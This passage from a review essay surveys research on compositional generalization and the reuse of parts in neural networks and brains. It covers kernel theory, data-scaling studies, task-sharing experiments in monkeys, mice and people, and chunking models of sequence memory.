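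Models can also fail when part of the input predicts the answer too well during training. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the correct category. The hardest version omits from training every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Guessing from the context alone is then right for two thirds of the training examples and wrong for every omitted case. Depending on the representation, kernel models either learned the rule and got all the omitted cases right, or used this shortcut and got them all wrong.

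Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar errors in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pictures of digits or objects. The networks' answers to new sums were too small, and the error shrank as the training set covered more pairs. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest context task. Kernel theory therefore describes some of the behaviour of networks whose representations change during training, although it does not limit what they can learn.

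The theory may also help explain an older dispute over whether disentangled representations, which encode separate concepts in separate components, improve compositional generalization. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite two studies from 2019 that suggested they do, and others from 2019 and 2022 that challenged this. Their own results show that disentangled representations are not sufficient. In the hardest context task, a small change to a network's depth or to the function its neurons apply can determine whether the network succeeds completely or fails completely, so earlier studies could have disagreed because of small differences like these.

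### Parts within parts

The kernel theory takes the parts as given. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) explains how training might find them when they are nested. It uses artificial data generated by the random hierarchy model, in which a class can be written as any of *m* strings of *s* high-level features. Each of those features can in turn be written as any of *m* strings of *s* lower-level features, and so on for *L* levels. The rules are random, except that no string stands for two different features.

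For example, suppose one way to write class 1 is *de*. If *d* can be written as *gh* or *ii*, and *e* as *hg* or *gi*, then *de* gives the four inputs *ghhg*, *ghgi*, *iihg* and *iigi*. A network has to recover the class from such inputs. The strings *gh* and *ii* are synonyms, because swapping them never changes the class. A network that treats synonyms alike can replace each two-symbol string with one symbol, which shortens the input from four symbols to two. Repeating this at the next level gives the class.

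A network can find the synonyms because of correlations. Random rules make some features more common in one class than in another, so both ways of writing *d* occur in each class with the same relative frequency. Strings with a different meaning usually have different frequencies. The question is how many examples it takes to tell the frequencies apart. Let *n* be the number of classes and *v* the number of features at each level. For a given position, *m*^*L* sequences of choices lead from a class to the *mv* possible strings, so the true frequencies vary by a fraction of about √(*mv*/*m*^*L*). With *P* training examples, chance adds an error of about √(*nmv*/*P*). These are equal when

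*P* = *n* × *m*^*L*.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that this formula closely matched the number of examples deep convolutional networks needed to bring test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. With eight classes, eight synonyms per feature and three levels, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. If each feature splits into two, each input is eight symbols long and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the networks need only about one in 4,096 of them.

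Cagnetta and colleagues also exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activation vector changed. The layers stopped responding to these exchanges at about the training-set size where the networks learned the task. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs to learn it. So did deep networks whose representations stayed almost fixed during training, which suggests that the representation must change for a network to learn the task from fewer examples. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between strings and classes, deep networks performed close to chance, in most cases even when trained on more than 90 percent of the possible inputs.

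The last result limits the argument from compression. Even when data has a short description in terms of parts, gradient descent can fail to find it because no single part helps predict the answer. In real data, single parts may help more. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms and estimate that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them. The synonym test also shows only that a layer ignores which version of a part is present, not that it represents the same part in the same way wherever it occurs.

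### More data or more combinations

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether more data leads to compositional generalization. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks from scratch to recognize two concepts, such as colour and shape. Each concept had *n* values, and each value appeared in *k* combinations during training. They then tested the networks on the combinations left out.

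When each concept had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks recognized familiar combinations almost perfectly. On new combinations, accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by around 78 percent, though accuracy for the orientation of one set of shapes fell by only 3 percent. Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 percent after the number of training images quadrupled.

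Adding combinations helped much more. Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations in training, using the largest available number of values. When training covered less than about 10 percent of combinations, even a linear probe trained on every combination recovered the concepts poorly. At moderate coverage the probe succeeded, but the networks recognized only 60 to 80 percent of new combinations. Above 75 percent coverage, accuracy exceeded 90 percent on most datasets, and sums of concept vectors explained more than 80 percent of the variation in the activation vectors. Something besides the share must matter, because two combinations out of three is already 67 percent. More values also helped when the total number of images stayed the same.

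This requirement is hard to meet because most noun-adjective pairings never occur even in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others if the representation is already additive and its concept vectors are linearly independent. Additivity would therefore make learning efficient, but these networks became strongly additive only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to generalize to. Pretraining on other images only partly solves this problem. With two combinations per value, the best pretrained model exceeded 90 percent accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset, but no model was perfect across all concepts and datasets.

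Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using a different kind of task. They start with *M* modules, each a matrix of weights. They multiply up to *K* modules by coefficients and add them to get the first-layer weights of a small network, and the task is to reproduce that network's outputs. With 16 modules, up to three per task and six possible coefficients for each, there are as many as 125,376 tasks. They gave ordinary networks a description of each task, trained them on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

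The networks generalized better to new tasks when they were trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also generalized better when they had enough data, even though they could memorize more. The result held for six ways of describing the task, including a verbal instruction and a set of examples. On new tasks, the networks' outputs accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the variation in the correct outputs.

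Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorizing every task takes exponentially many. The theorem does not show that training produces this compact solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does. Linear probes could also recover the modules and their weights from the networks' hidden layers, although a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses them as parts.

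The two studies mostly agree when we distinguish the number of examples from the number of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues increased their data by adding new combinations of modules, which is also the kind of increase that helped Uselis and colleagues' networks. Adding red squares and blue circles to a training set of red circles favors separate representations of color and shape, while adding more photographs of red circles does not.

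Which combinations occur in training also matters. Redhardt and colleagues require that every module appear in training and that no group of modules always appear apart from the rest. The same problem can arise with images. Suppose red and blue occur only on circles and squares, while green and yellow occur only on triangles and stars. Each value occurs in two combinations, but the data are not enough to determine whether the difference between the two groups of images comes from colour or shape.

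Model size has not always helped. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which language models translated sentences into structured representations of their meaning. When the models were fine-tuned on the task, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

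### The same output from different parts

All of this evidence relies mainly on networks' outputs, on probes or on averages over many activation vectors. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that such evidence can hide a serious problem. They criticize the widespread belief that internal representations improve as networks grow and perform better. They propose instead the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained on a specific objective, typically by gradient descent.

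In a fractured representation, the information behind a single ability is split into separate, partly redundant pieces. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent affect each other. For example, two networks could draw exactly the same face, with two identical eyes, but compute it differently. A network with reusable parts might compute the shape of an eye once and use it twice. A fractured network might compute each eye separately, and if it is also entangled, changing the left eye might move the mouth.

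These two networks produce identical images, so a perfect score on the finished image would not be evidence of reusable parts. Both also have an error of zero, so the training objective does not distinguish them either. The difference would matter when someone edited the network or trained it further. Changing the shape of both eyes would take one adjustment in the first network and two in the second, possibly with side effects.

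Kumar and colleagues support their hypothesis by comparing networks evolved through an open-ended search guided by people with networks trained only to reproduce the evolved networks' final outputs. According to Elmoznino and colleagues, the evolved networks had more unified representations with more clearly separated factors. The comparison shows that networks with the same behaviour can be organized differently inside, and that training does not automatically produce the more reusable organization.

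It is less clear why the evolved networks were better organized. They differed from the trained networks in both the search method and the intermediate results that led to the final one. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that this history was responsible, because each stage could build on parts from earlier stages. Their own experiment gives this idea limited support. They evolved image-generating networks with the same algorithm under two rewards, one for compositional structure and one for total structure. The networks were similar in size, but those evolved for compositional structure reused their internal features more. Each reward had only three runs, and the images also differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of history.

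The comparison also involves a task that puts little pressure on gradient descent to reuse parts. A network that has to reproduce one fixed output never faces a new combination, so duplicated parts don't hurt its performance. In the experiments by Uselis and colleagues and by Redhardt and colleagues, reusable structure appeared when training covered many combinations. Fracture may therefore be most common where coverage is poor. But even after training on enormous numbers of images, large image encoders show something similar when the direction for "three" among digits differs from the direction for "three" among fingers.

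*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the hypothesis in terms of interventions. Two representations can produce the same observed outputs but different results when one of the underlying causes is changed. This suggests testing for fracture by editing a supposed part and checking that the intended change occurs everywhere it should and nothing else changes. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS mostly succeeded, which is evidence against severe entanglement in those tasks. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because editing a word in one sentence does not show whether the model uses the same component for that word in other kinds of text.

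## Reuse of the same parts across tasks in networks and brains

A network or brain can succeed at two similar tasks without using the same part for both, so researchers have to test whether the part is shared. Most studies use cross-task decoding, remove the supposed part, or do both.

Cross-task decoding trains a linear probe, which neuroscientists usually call a classifier or decoder, on one task and tests it on another. Suppose changing a stimulus from green to red in task A changes the activity of two neurons by (1, 0). A probe trained in task A will use only the first neuron. If the change in task B is also (1, 0), the same probe will work. If it is (0, 1), a new probe could read colour in task B just as well, but the old one would do no better than guessing. The directions that carry one kind of information form a subspace, so a probe that transfers is evidence that the two tasks share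 a subspace.

A probe can transfer between tasks without reading the intended feature. If red calls for the same movement in both tasks, a probe meant to read colour may have learned to read the movement instead. And as with any probe, success does not show that the system uses the information.

Removing a part tests whether the system uses it. If tasks A and B need the part and task C does not, disabling it should impair A and B but not C. Task C is a necessary comparison because damage to almost any part of a network can lower its performance.

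### Modules, motifs and a two-step answer

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied the removal test to artificial networks. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. Three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn the rule as a single pattern, or check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results.

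To tell these apart, they froze the trained weights and learned a mask that switched some of them off, looking for the smallest subnetwork that could still judge "inside". If the two checks are separate, this subnetwork should do well when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" condition and badly when it breaks only the "touching" condition. Deleting the subnetwork should produce the opposite pattern.

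Many networks showed this pattern, including a small language model on a similar task with sentences. But the separation was often incomplete. In a task that combined touching with number, a compact subnetwork checked for touching, while the check for number was more spread out. In three cases, including the check for number, the results did not differ significantly from those of a randomly initialized network.

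These subnetworks are modules, but the experiment does not show that they are reused, because each network learned only one rule. Csordás and colleagues used similar masks in 2021 to look for reuse and did not find it. A network trained on both addition and multiplication had a different subnetwork for each, and subnetworks that solved some of the commands in SCAN often failed on others. Lepori and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not look for specific subroutines, such as one that repeats an action. These might be shared even if the larger subnetworks are not.

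Recurrent networks provided clearer examples of reuse. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo reported in 2024 that recurrent networks trained on many tasks reuse dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity over time that each carry out one computation. For example, tasks that require remembering a direction can share the motif that holds it in memory.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They described the model's activity in terms of features, which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and traced how these features influence one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas as an intermediate step, and these activated features that favour the answer "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin,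 so the model seems to combine a two-step computation with something closer to a memorized pair.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing some features and measuring the effect on other features and on the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. The step from state to capital evidently works with different states, much as a role can take different fillers, although the model may still store each state's capital separately. The experiment does not show whether unrelated tasks use the same Texas features.

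### Three tasks with shared parts

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for reuse in the brains of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw a coloured shape and four targets, one towards each corner of the screen, and answered by looking at a target. The colours ranged between red and green, and the shapes between two forms called "bunny" and "tee". The monkeys learned three tasks:

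| Task | Feature to judge | Correct target |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

C1 combines the colour judgement of C2 with the two responses of S1. The monkeys did one task per block of trials, and the task changed once they performed well enough, usually at 70 percent correct. No cue identified the new task, but the pair of correct targets always changed between blocks. After C2, a monkey therefore had to use its rewards to work out whether to judge shape or colour. In 80 percent of trials, the correct response to the stimulus differed between S1 and C1, so the monkeys could not do well if they confused the two tasks. They averaged 77 to 83 percent correct on S1 and C1, and 92 percent on C2.

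Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in following task rules, and 601 neurons in four other regions. They pooled neurons from different days into one artificial population by matching trials of the same type. A colour probe trained on prefrontal activity in C2 also worked in C1 from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and one trained in C1 worked in C2 from 84 milliseconds. Response probes trained in S1 worked in C1, and vice versa, from 128 milliseconds.

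The transfer of the colour probe is the more important result. S1 and C1 require the same eye movements, so it is not surprising that all five regions used a shared code for them. C1 and C2 require different movements, but in both tasks the target for red is on the right and the target for green is on the left. The probe could therefore have learned to distinguish right from left instead of colour. Probes for the direction of the response transferred only weakly between C1 and C2, which makes this less likely, but this control used just 95 prefrontal neurons from one monkey.

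During C1, information about colour appeared in the subspace shared with C2 about 63 milliseconds before information about the response appeared in the subspace shared with S1. Tafazoli and colleagues found that the strength of the colour signal in a given C1 trial predicted the strength of the later response signal for the upper-left and lower-right targets, but not for the other two. In C2, it predicted the response signal only for those other two targets. The same colour code therefore seems to feed into whichever responses the current task requires.

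### How the monkeys' beliefs selected the parts

If tasks share parts, something has to select the right ones for the current task. The monkeys needed many trials to work out whether they were doing S1 or C1, so Tafazoli and colleagues could observe how this selection developed. They trained a classifier to identify the task from prefrontal activity before the stimulus appeared, using trials near the end of each block, when the monkeys performed well. They applied it to the beginning of C1 blocks and used its output as a measure of the monkey's belief about the task.

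The belief depended on which task the monkey had done before the intervening C2 block. If it had done S1, the classifier identified the current task as C1 in only 42 percent of the first 40 trials and 54 percent of trials 71 to 110. If it had done C1, the classifier already identified the current task as C1 in 67 percent of the first 40 trials. In the first 20 trials, the monkeys also performed about 10 percentage points better if the earlier block had been C1 rather than S1.

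As the monkeys switched from S1 to C1, the accuracy of the shared colour probe rose from 64 to 69 percent, while that of the shape probe fell from 53 to 49 percent, about chance. The response code stayed roughly constant, as expected, because S1 and C1 use the same responses. A stronger belief in C1 before the stimulus was also associated with a stronger colour signal after it. These effects are small, and the increase in colour accuracy is only just significant (*p* = 0.048).

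Tafazoli and colleagues describe the change as a rescaling of the neural representation, in which the distance between red and green grew relative to the distance between the two shapes. This could help because tasks that share parts can interfere with one another. For example, the correct response to a red bunny is the upper-left target in S1 but the lower-right target in C1. Weakening the shape signal during C1 reduces this conflict without requiring a separate colour code for each task.

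The brain could adjust the responses more quickly because the pair of correct targets changed with every block. The prefrontal signal for the wrong pair weakened within three to six trials, while the colour and shape signals took many more trials to change.

### Limits of the monkey study

Tafazoli and colleagues' evidence is correlational. They did not disable the colour code to see whether this impaired performance on C1 and C2 but not S1. The trial-by-trial link between colour and response in C1 also depends on only 63 neurons from one monkey. The study used only three tasks, so it is unclear how widely the brain would reuse these subspaces.

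Sharing was also much more limited outside the prefrontal cortex. In the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and inferior temporal cortex, colour probes transferred less well between tasks, and shared colour information appeared later than task-specific information. In the striatum, a deeper region, probes could read colour within a single task but did not transfer significantly between tasks. Some of this difference may be due to sample size, because the colour analysis used 403 prefrontal neurons but only 54 parietal and 110 striatal ones. Sample size less easily explains why the shared information appeared later.

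A mixture of shared and separate codes could be useful, because separate codes protect tasks from interference and a shared code lets learning in one task help in another. The monkeys learned C1 last, after S1 and C2, but the study did not test whether the earlier tasks made C1 easier to learn. The monkeys had also trained for three to five years, and Tafazoli and colleagues note that one might have expected such long training to produce separate codes.

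### One memory subspace for different contents

The monkeys reused codes for particular kinds of information, such as colour. A brain might also reuse a computation for different kinds of information, as a computer can use the same memory for text and pictures. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, a preprint, looked for this in mice. (Buschman is also an author of the monkey study.)

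The mice heard two tones, each either high or low, with a one-second delay after each. They then had to lick a spout only if the tones matched. During the first delay they had to remember the first tone, but during the second they could remember their decision instead. The mice were right in 76 percent of trials on average.

Osako and colleagues recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, a probe trained to read the first tone during the first delay could also read the upcoming decision during the second delay, and vice versa. The first tone did not predict the decision, because all four pairs of tones were equally common. The subspaces for the tone and the decision also overlapped more when the mice performed better. The parietal cortex showed less sharing.

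The overlap may not reflect a general-purpose memory. The low tone matched licking and the high tone matched not licking, which Osako and colleagues attribute to the order of training. The mice had first learned pairs that began with a low tone, so a low second tone meant they should lick. Control analyses suggested that neither the licking movement nor a general preference for one tone explained the overlap. But the shared direction could still partly represent a learned association between low tones and reward.

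The neurons also formed clusters with different patterns of activity. In the prefrontal cortex, a tone cluster mainly distinguished the tones while they played, and a memory cluster mainly carried information during the delays. To test what these clusters do, Osako and colleagues trained artificial recurrent networks to reproduce the mice's behaviour and neural activity. Silencing the model's tone cluster impaired performance when a tone was playing, and silencing its memory cluster impaired performance late in the delays. They did not silence individual clusters in the mice, so the causal evidence comes only from the model, and it concerns reuse at different moments within a single task.

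### Five choice tasks in one network

In artificial networks, researchers can also remove a part and test the effect on several tasks. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 recurrent networks, each on the same five tasks. The standard task was to choose between different amounts of two goods. The others involved uncertain rewards, bundles of goods, a third option, or two offers presented one after the other. The networks learned from rewards to choose the most valuable offer in more than 90 percent of trials.

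Battista and colleagues compared the networks' activity during the cue that indicated which task was coming. The subspaces for the four tasks with simultaneous offers largely overlapped, while the subspace for the sequential task was nearly at right angles to them. The sequential task differs because the network has to store the first offer until the second appears.

The overlap could reflect how similar the four tasks are, so the removal experiments are more informative. Silencing one cluster of units mainly impaired the sequential task, and silencing another mainly impaired the task with three options. Silencing a third cluster badly impaired all five tasks. The sequential task therefore shared part of its computation with the other tasks, even though activity during its cue was nearly orthogonal to theirs, which shows that tasks can use separate subspaces at one stage without being separate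 throughout.

Networks also learned the three-option, bundle and sequential tasks in fewer trials if they had first learned simpler tasks. Learning the standard task reduced the number of trials, and then learning the task with uncertain rewards reduced it further. Some of this benefit may come from general skills, such as waiting for the signal to respond, rather than from reusing the computation of value.

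Without further training, networks trained only on the three-option task could do the standard and uncertain-reward tasks with high accuracy. But networks trained only on the standard task failed badly on the sequential one, because they had not learned to hold an offer in memory.

### Combining simple tasks in people

In *Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation*, Lee, Hazeltine and Jiang (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to test reuse in 40 people. The participants first learned six simple tasks, A to F. In each, they saw a cue for one visual feature and then judged whether a picture had that feature. Each composite task combined two simple tasks, and participants judged whether exactly one of the two cued features was present.

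The participants practised the composite tasks AB, BC, DE and EF, then did four new ones. Two of these, AC and DF, combined tasks that had both been paired with the same third task (B for AC, E for DF). The tasks in the other two, AD and CF, had no such link. If people also learn indirect connections between tasks, they should find AC and DF easier to learn than AD and CF.

A decoder trained on EEG from the simple tasks could detect traces of those tasks during composite tasks. In the practised combinations, these traces lasted from about 150 to 1,200 milliseconds after the picture appeared (*p* < 0.001). This is good evidence that the simple and composite tasks share some neural activity. But each simple task required attention to a particular visual feature, and the decoder relied strongly on electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual areas. It may therefore have detected attention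 to that feature rather than a more abstract representation of the task.

Lee and colleagues also found a trace of B while people did AC, even though AC does not require B. This trace appeared between 850 and 1,000 milliseconds and was stronger than the trace of E, which people had practised equally often (*p* = 0.048). After adjustment for other influences, response times fell by 3.05 milliseconds per trial in the linked combinations and 2.11 in the unlinked ones (*p* = 0.049). Accuracy did not differ significantly.

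The faster improvement partly reflects a slower start. In the first block of new tasks, people were about 7 milliseconds slower on the linked combinations than on the unlinked ones, but in the last block they were about 10 milliseconds faster. People with a stronger trace of the missing task in the first block tended to be slower in that block but faster in the last one. This fits the idea that the extra task first interferes and later helps, but a correlation across 40 people cannot establish that. When Lee and colleagues compared linked and unlinked combinations directly, the trace was not significantly stronger in the linked ones. The evidence that B helps people learn AC is therefore much weaker than the evidence that composite tasks reuse their own components.

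## Sequential memory as chains and chunks

Parts can also be combined over time. A melody or a walk through a town consists of familiar items in a particular order, and a memory for sequences has to store the order as well as the items. The simplest such memory is a chain, which links each item only to its successor.

### Chains of items

A transition table builds a chain by counting how often each item follows another. It has a row for each current item and a column for each possible next item. After the sequence A-C-E, the row for A has a 1 under C, and the row for C has a 1 under E. Starting at A and repeatedly looking up the next item replays the sequence. Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities of a first-order Markov chain.

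A neural network can hold the same table in its weights. If *x*ₜ is the activation vector for the item at step *t*, the weight matrix is

W = Σ *x*ₜ₊₁*x*ₜᵀ,

where each term is a tensor product, with the next item as the filler and the current item as its role. Let *a*, *c* and *e* be the vectors for A, C and E. After A-C-E, W = *ca*ᵀ + *ec*ᵀ. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then W*a* = *c* and W*c* = *e*, so feeding each output back in replays the sequence.

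According to *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023), many models of sequence memory learn their weights with a Hebbian rule that strengthens connections from the neurons active at one step to those active at the next. If the patterns overlap, recalling the next one also brings back traces of patterns that follow the others, which limits how much the network can store. *Phase Diagram and Storage Capacity of Sequence Processing Neural Networks* gives a limit of about 0.27 patterns per neuron, or about 270 patterns for 1,000 neurons, for sequences in a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory. The limit is about 0.14 per neuron when the network has to hold each pattern steady.

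Other designs can store much more. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* adds a strong nonlinearity to the comparison between the network's current state and the stored patterns. *Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) proves that even a classical network can hold a number of repeating cycles that grows almost exponentially with its size, if its connections form suitable blocks. But it gives no local learning rule that would produce those blocks.

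### What happens when two sequences share an item

A chain cannot keep two sequences separate if they share an item, however much capacity it has. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of A-C-E and B-C-D. After one presentation of each, the row for C has a 1 under E and a 1 under D. Starting from A, the chain moves to C and then gives E and D a probability of one half each. It therefore predicts A-C-D, which never occurred, as strongly as A-C-E. In the neural version, W*c* = *e* + *d*. The vector for C is the same whether A or B came before it, so it contains no information that could favour E.

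A table with longer contexts avoids the error by having one row for "A then C" and another for "B then C". But this is a conjunctive code for the recent past, so the number of rows multiplies with each letter of context. With 26 letters, a table needs 26 rows for contexts of one letter, 676 for two and 456,976 for four. Each context also has to recur before the table can learn much from it. George and colleagues simulated an agent wandering through a room with 48 places but only four colours, where the same sequence hardly ever repeats.

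A method that uses fewer resources adds a second table that links each item to the one two steps later. After A-C, E gets support from both A and C, while D gets support only from C. This solves the original example but fails if the network must also learn A-F-D and B-F-E. Each of A, B, C and F then supports D and E equally, and only the combination of the first two items determines the third. Adding up separate contributions has the same limit here as in the earlier example of black circles and white triangles.

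### Building chunks from smaller chunks

A memory can store only the runs of items that recur, instead of every possible context. A run stored and reused as one unit is called a chunk. *Learning Structure from the Ground up* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the letters DFJKJKJKDFDFJKJKDFDF. Someone who reads them once may remember DF and JK as units, which reduces 20 letters to 10 chunks.

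Wu and colleagues' hierarchical chunking model builds such units from the bottom up. Its dictionary starts with single items, and the idealized version of the model then repeats four steps:

1. Read the sequence from the beginning, always taking the longest chunk in the dictionary that matches what comes next.
2. Count how often each chunk occurs and how often it follows each other chunk.
3. Use a chi-squared test to find neighbours whose co-occurrence chance would not easily explain, with a threshold of 5 percent.
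4. Among these pairs, merge the one with the highest joint probability and add the result to the dictionary.

The process stops when the chunks appear to occur independently of one another. The parts of a merged chunk stay in the dictionary, so the model can still use them separately.

Take the sequence

ABC · AB · DAB · ABC · DAB · ABC ·

where a dot is a pause, which the model never merges with anything. There are 23 symbols, including six As and six Bs, and B follows A six times. If A and B occurred independently, we would expect this about 6 × 6 / 23 = 1.6 times. The model merges them, reads the sequence again with AB as one unit, and continues:

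| Merge | Times together | Expected by chance | Units in the sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 6 | 1.6 | 17 |
| AB + C | 3 | 1.1 | 14 |
| D + AB | 2 | 0.4 | 12 |

Each merge shortens the sequence by the number of times the pair occurred. The model learns AB once and reuses it in ABC and DAB, while AB still occurs alone. All three merges meet the 5 percent threshold, but counts this small make the test unreliable, so a real application would need a longer sequence.

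The test distinguishes the model from byte-pair encoding, which divides text into tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours. Two items can often be neighbours just because both are common, and the test is meant to prevent such merges.

Chunks also save memory. The final dictionary in the example has eight entries, including the single letters and the pause, so a table of transitions between them has 64 cells. Wu and colleagues explain in the paper's *Supplementary Information* (2022) that an equivalent Markov chain needs a separate state for every position in every chunk. In this example it needs 13 states and 169 cells, and the gap widens as chunks get longer. Chunks can also prevent the error with A-C-E and B-C-D. If both sequences recur often enough to become chunks, the C in ACE leads only to E.

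### What the chunking model learned

Wu and colleagues prove that, given an endless sequence, the idealized model recovers the exact hierarchy of chunks that generated it. They assume that the sequence comes from the kind of process the model is designed to detect, in which chunks occur independently and each new chunk joins two existing ones.

On finite sequences generated from random hierarchies, the chunking model learned from less data than a recurrent network did, and its advantage grew with the number of chunks in the hierarchy. This comparison favours the chunking model because the data matched its assumptions. The recurrent network also went through the data only once, in stretches of three symbols, which may have made longer chunks hard to learn. In a separate test, the chunking model still learned when random errors replaced up to 10 percent of the symbols.

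Wu and colleagues also compared the model with 47 people who pressed keys in response to a sequence made of two chunks, ABC and D. People responded faster to items they could predict, so their response times showed which chunks they had learned. Both the people and the model began to form longer chunks early, while the recurrent network did not until after 300 steps. The model's predictions were more strongly related to the response times than those of the network or PARSER, an earlier chunking model. No chunk in this experiment occurred inside two larger ones, so the experiment tests how chunks grow but not how people reuse them.

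Reuse matters more when the environment changes. Wu and colleagues trained the model on one set of chunks and then gave it new sequences. When the new hierarchy contained some of the old chunks, the model performed better over the first 500 trials than one that started from nothing. When there was little overlap, it did worse at first because the old chunks led it to divide the sequence in the wrong places, but it eventually recovered. Since the dictionary lists every chunk, a researcher can compare it with a new task's chunks and predict whether earlier learning will help or interfere.

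The model can also find chunks that span both space and time. In an animation of a squid, it found chunks for a moving tentacle and a rising bubble. Wu and colleagues tested it on inputs with at most 625 dimensions and set in advance how quickly it forgets unused chunks.

Another limitation is that a chunk specifies its exact contents. The sequences 12221212 and 34443434 share a pattern but no digits, so the basic model cannot reuse a chunk from one in the other. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (2024) presents a later model that combines chunking with abstraction. As Wu (2025) explains in *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences*, the model groups chunks that appear in similar contexts into a variable, then learns larger chunks that contain the variable. The variable resembles a role because different chunks can fill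 it.

### Looking for chunks in neural activity

Unlike the chunking model, an ordinary neural network doesn't store its chunks in an explicit dictionary. In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) proposed that a trained network's activity contains recurring patterns that mirror those in its training data. They extended this work later that year in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, proposing chunking as an alternative to sparse autoencoders.

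They began with a recurrent network of 12 units, trained to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among many Es. They sorted each unit's activity into numbered levels, so that each activation vector became a string of 12 digits. The string for A, for example, was 221103343111. They then merged strings that often occurred next to each other, which revealed chunks in the network's activity. A lookup table from strings to letters identified every input letter in the test data.

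Of 16 sampled strings, A, B, C and D had one each, and E had 12. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses different states for E in different contexts. They investigated this with the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, where the letter after AB depends on the word. Trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones, although the clustering method may have created some of the extra states. Unlike a simple transition table, a recurrent network can apparently record how it reached an item.

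To test whether a network could reuse a chunk, researchers trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then on the new word ABCDLMN. In one network, whenever the input was D, they replaced the network's activity with the pattern that normally occurs at K in JKLMN. This made the network predict L next, and it learned the new word with fewer errors than the unaltered network. The stored pattern for "LMN comes next" can thus work after a different beginning. But the researchers had to insert the pattern, so the experiment does not show that networks reuse chunks by themselves.

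A method called population averaging detects words in the activation vectors of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which have 4,096 entries each. It averages the vectors at every occurrence of a word and keeps only the neurons whose activity stays close to the average each time. A new vector counts as an instance of the word if the activity of those neurons is close enough to their averages. The method detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors across the model's layers, and did better than individual latents from a sparse autoencoder.

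These results have three limitations. The training and test data for the three words were two similar passages about cheesecake. Population averaging uses labelled examples and many neurons at once, so comparing it with a linear probe would be fairer than comparing it with single latents. Recognizing the word that a model has just read is also fairly easy, because the word's vector enters the network at the first layer.

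In harder tests, Wu and colleagues looked for traces of the 100 most common English words up to two tokens before or after each word, and got better results for words with specific meanings than for prepositions. They also used 20 stories with a common plot, such as going somewhere for food, buying it, eating it and reacting, and 13 controls that broke the pattern. The resulting detector responded to new stories with the same plot but not to the controls, although the test included only 33 stories.

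Setting the selected neurons to their averages for "cheese" steered the model towards writing about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. The examples show that such edits can work, but not how reliably they do.

A third method needs no labels. For each layer, Wu and colleagues learned a dictionary of 2,000 vectors from the model's activity as it processed Jane Austen's *Emma*, then matched each activation vector to the most similar entry. Some entries closely matched grammatical categories, such as possessive nouns. In the tenth layer, the average cosine between a vector and its best entry was about 0.5, and at that value the entry accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length. This method is closer to a conjunctive code because it describes each vector with a single entry instead of a sum of entries.

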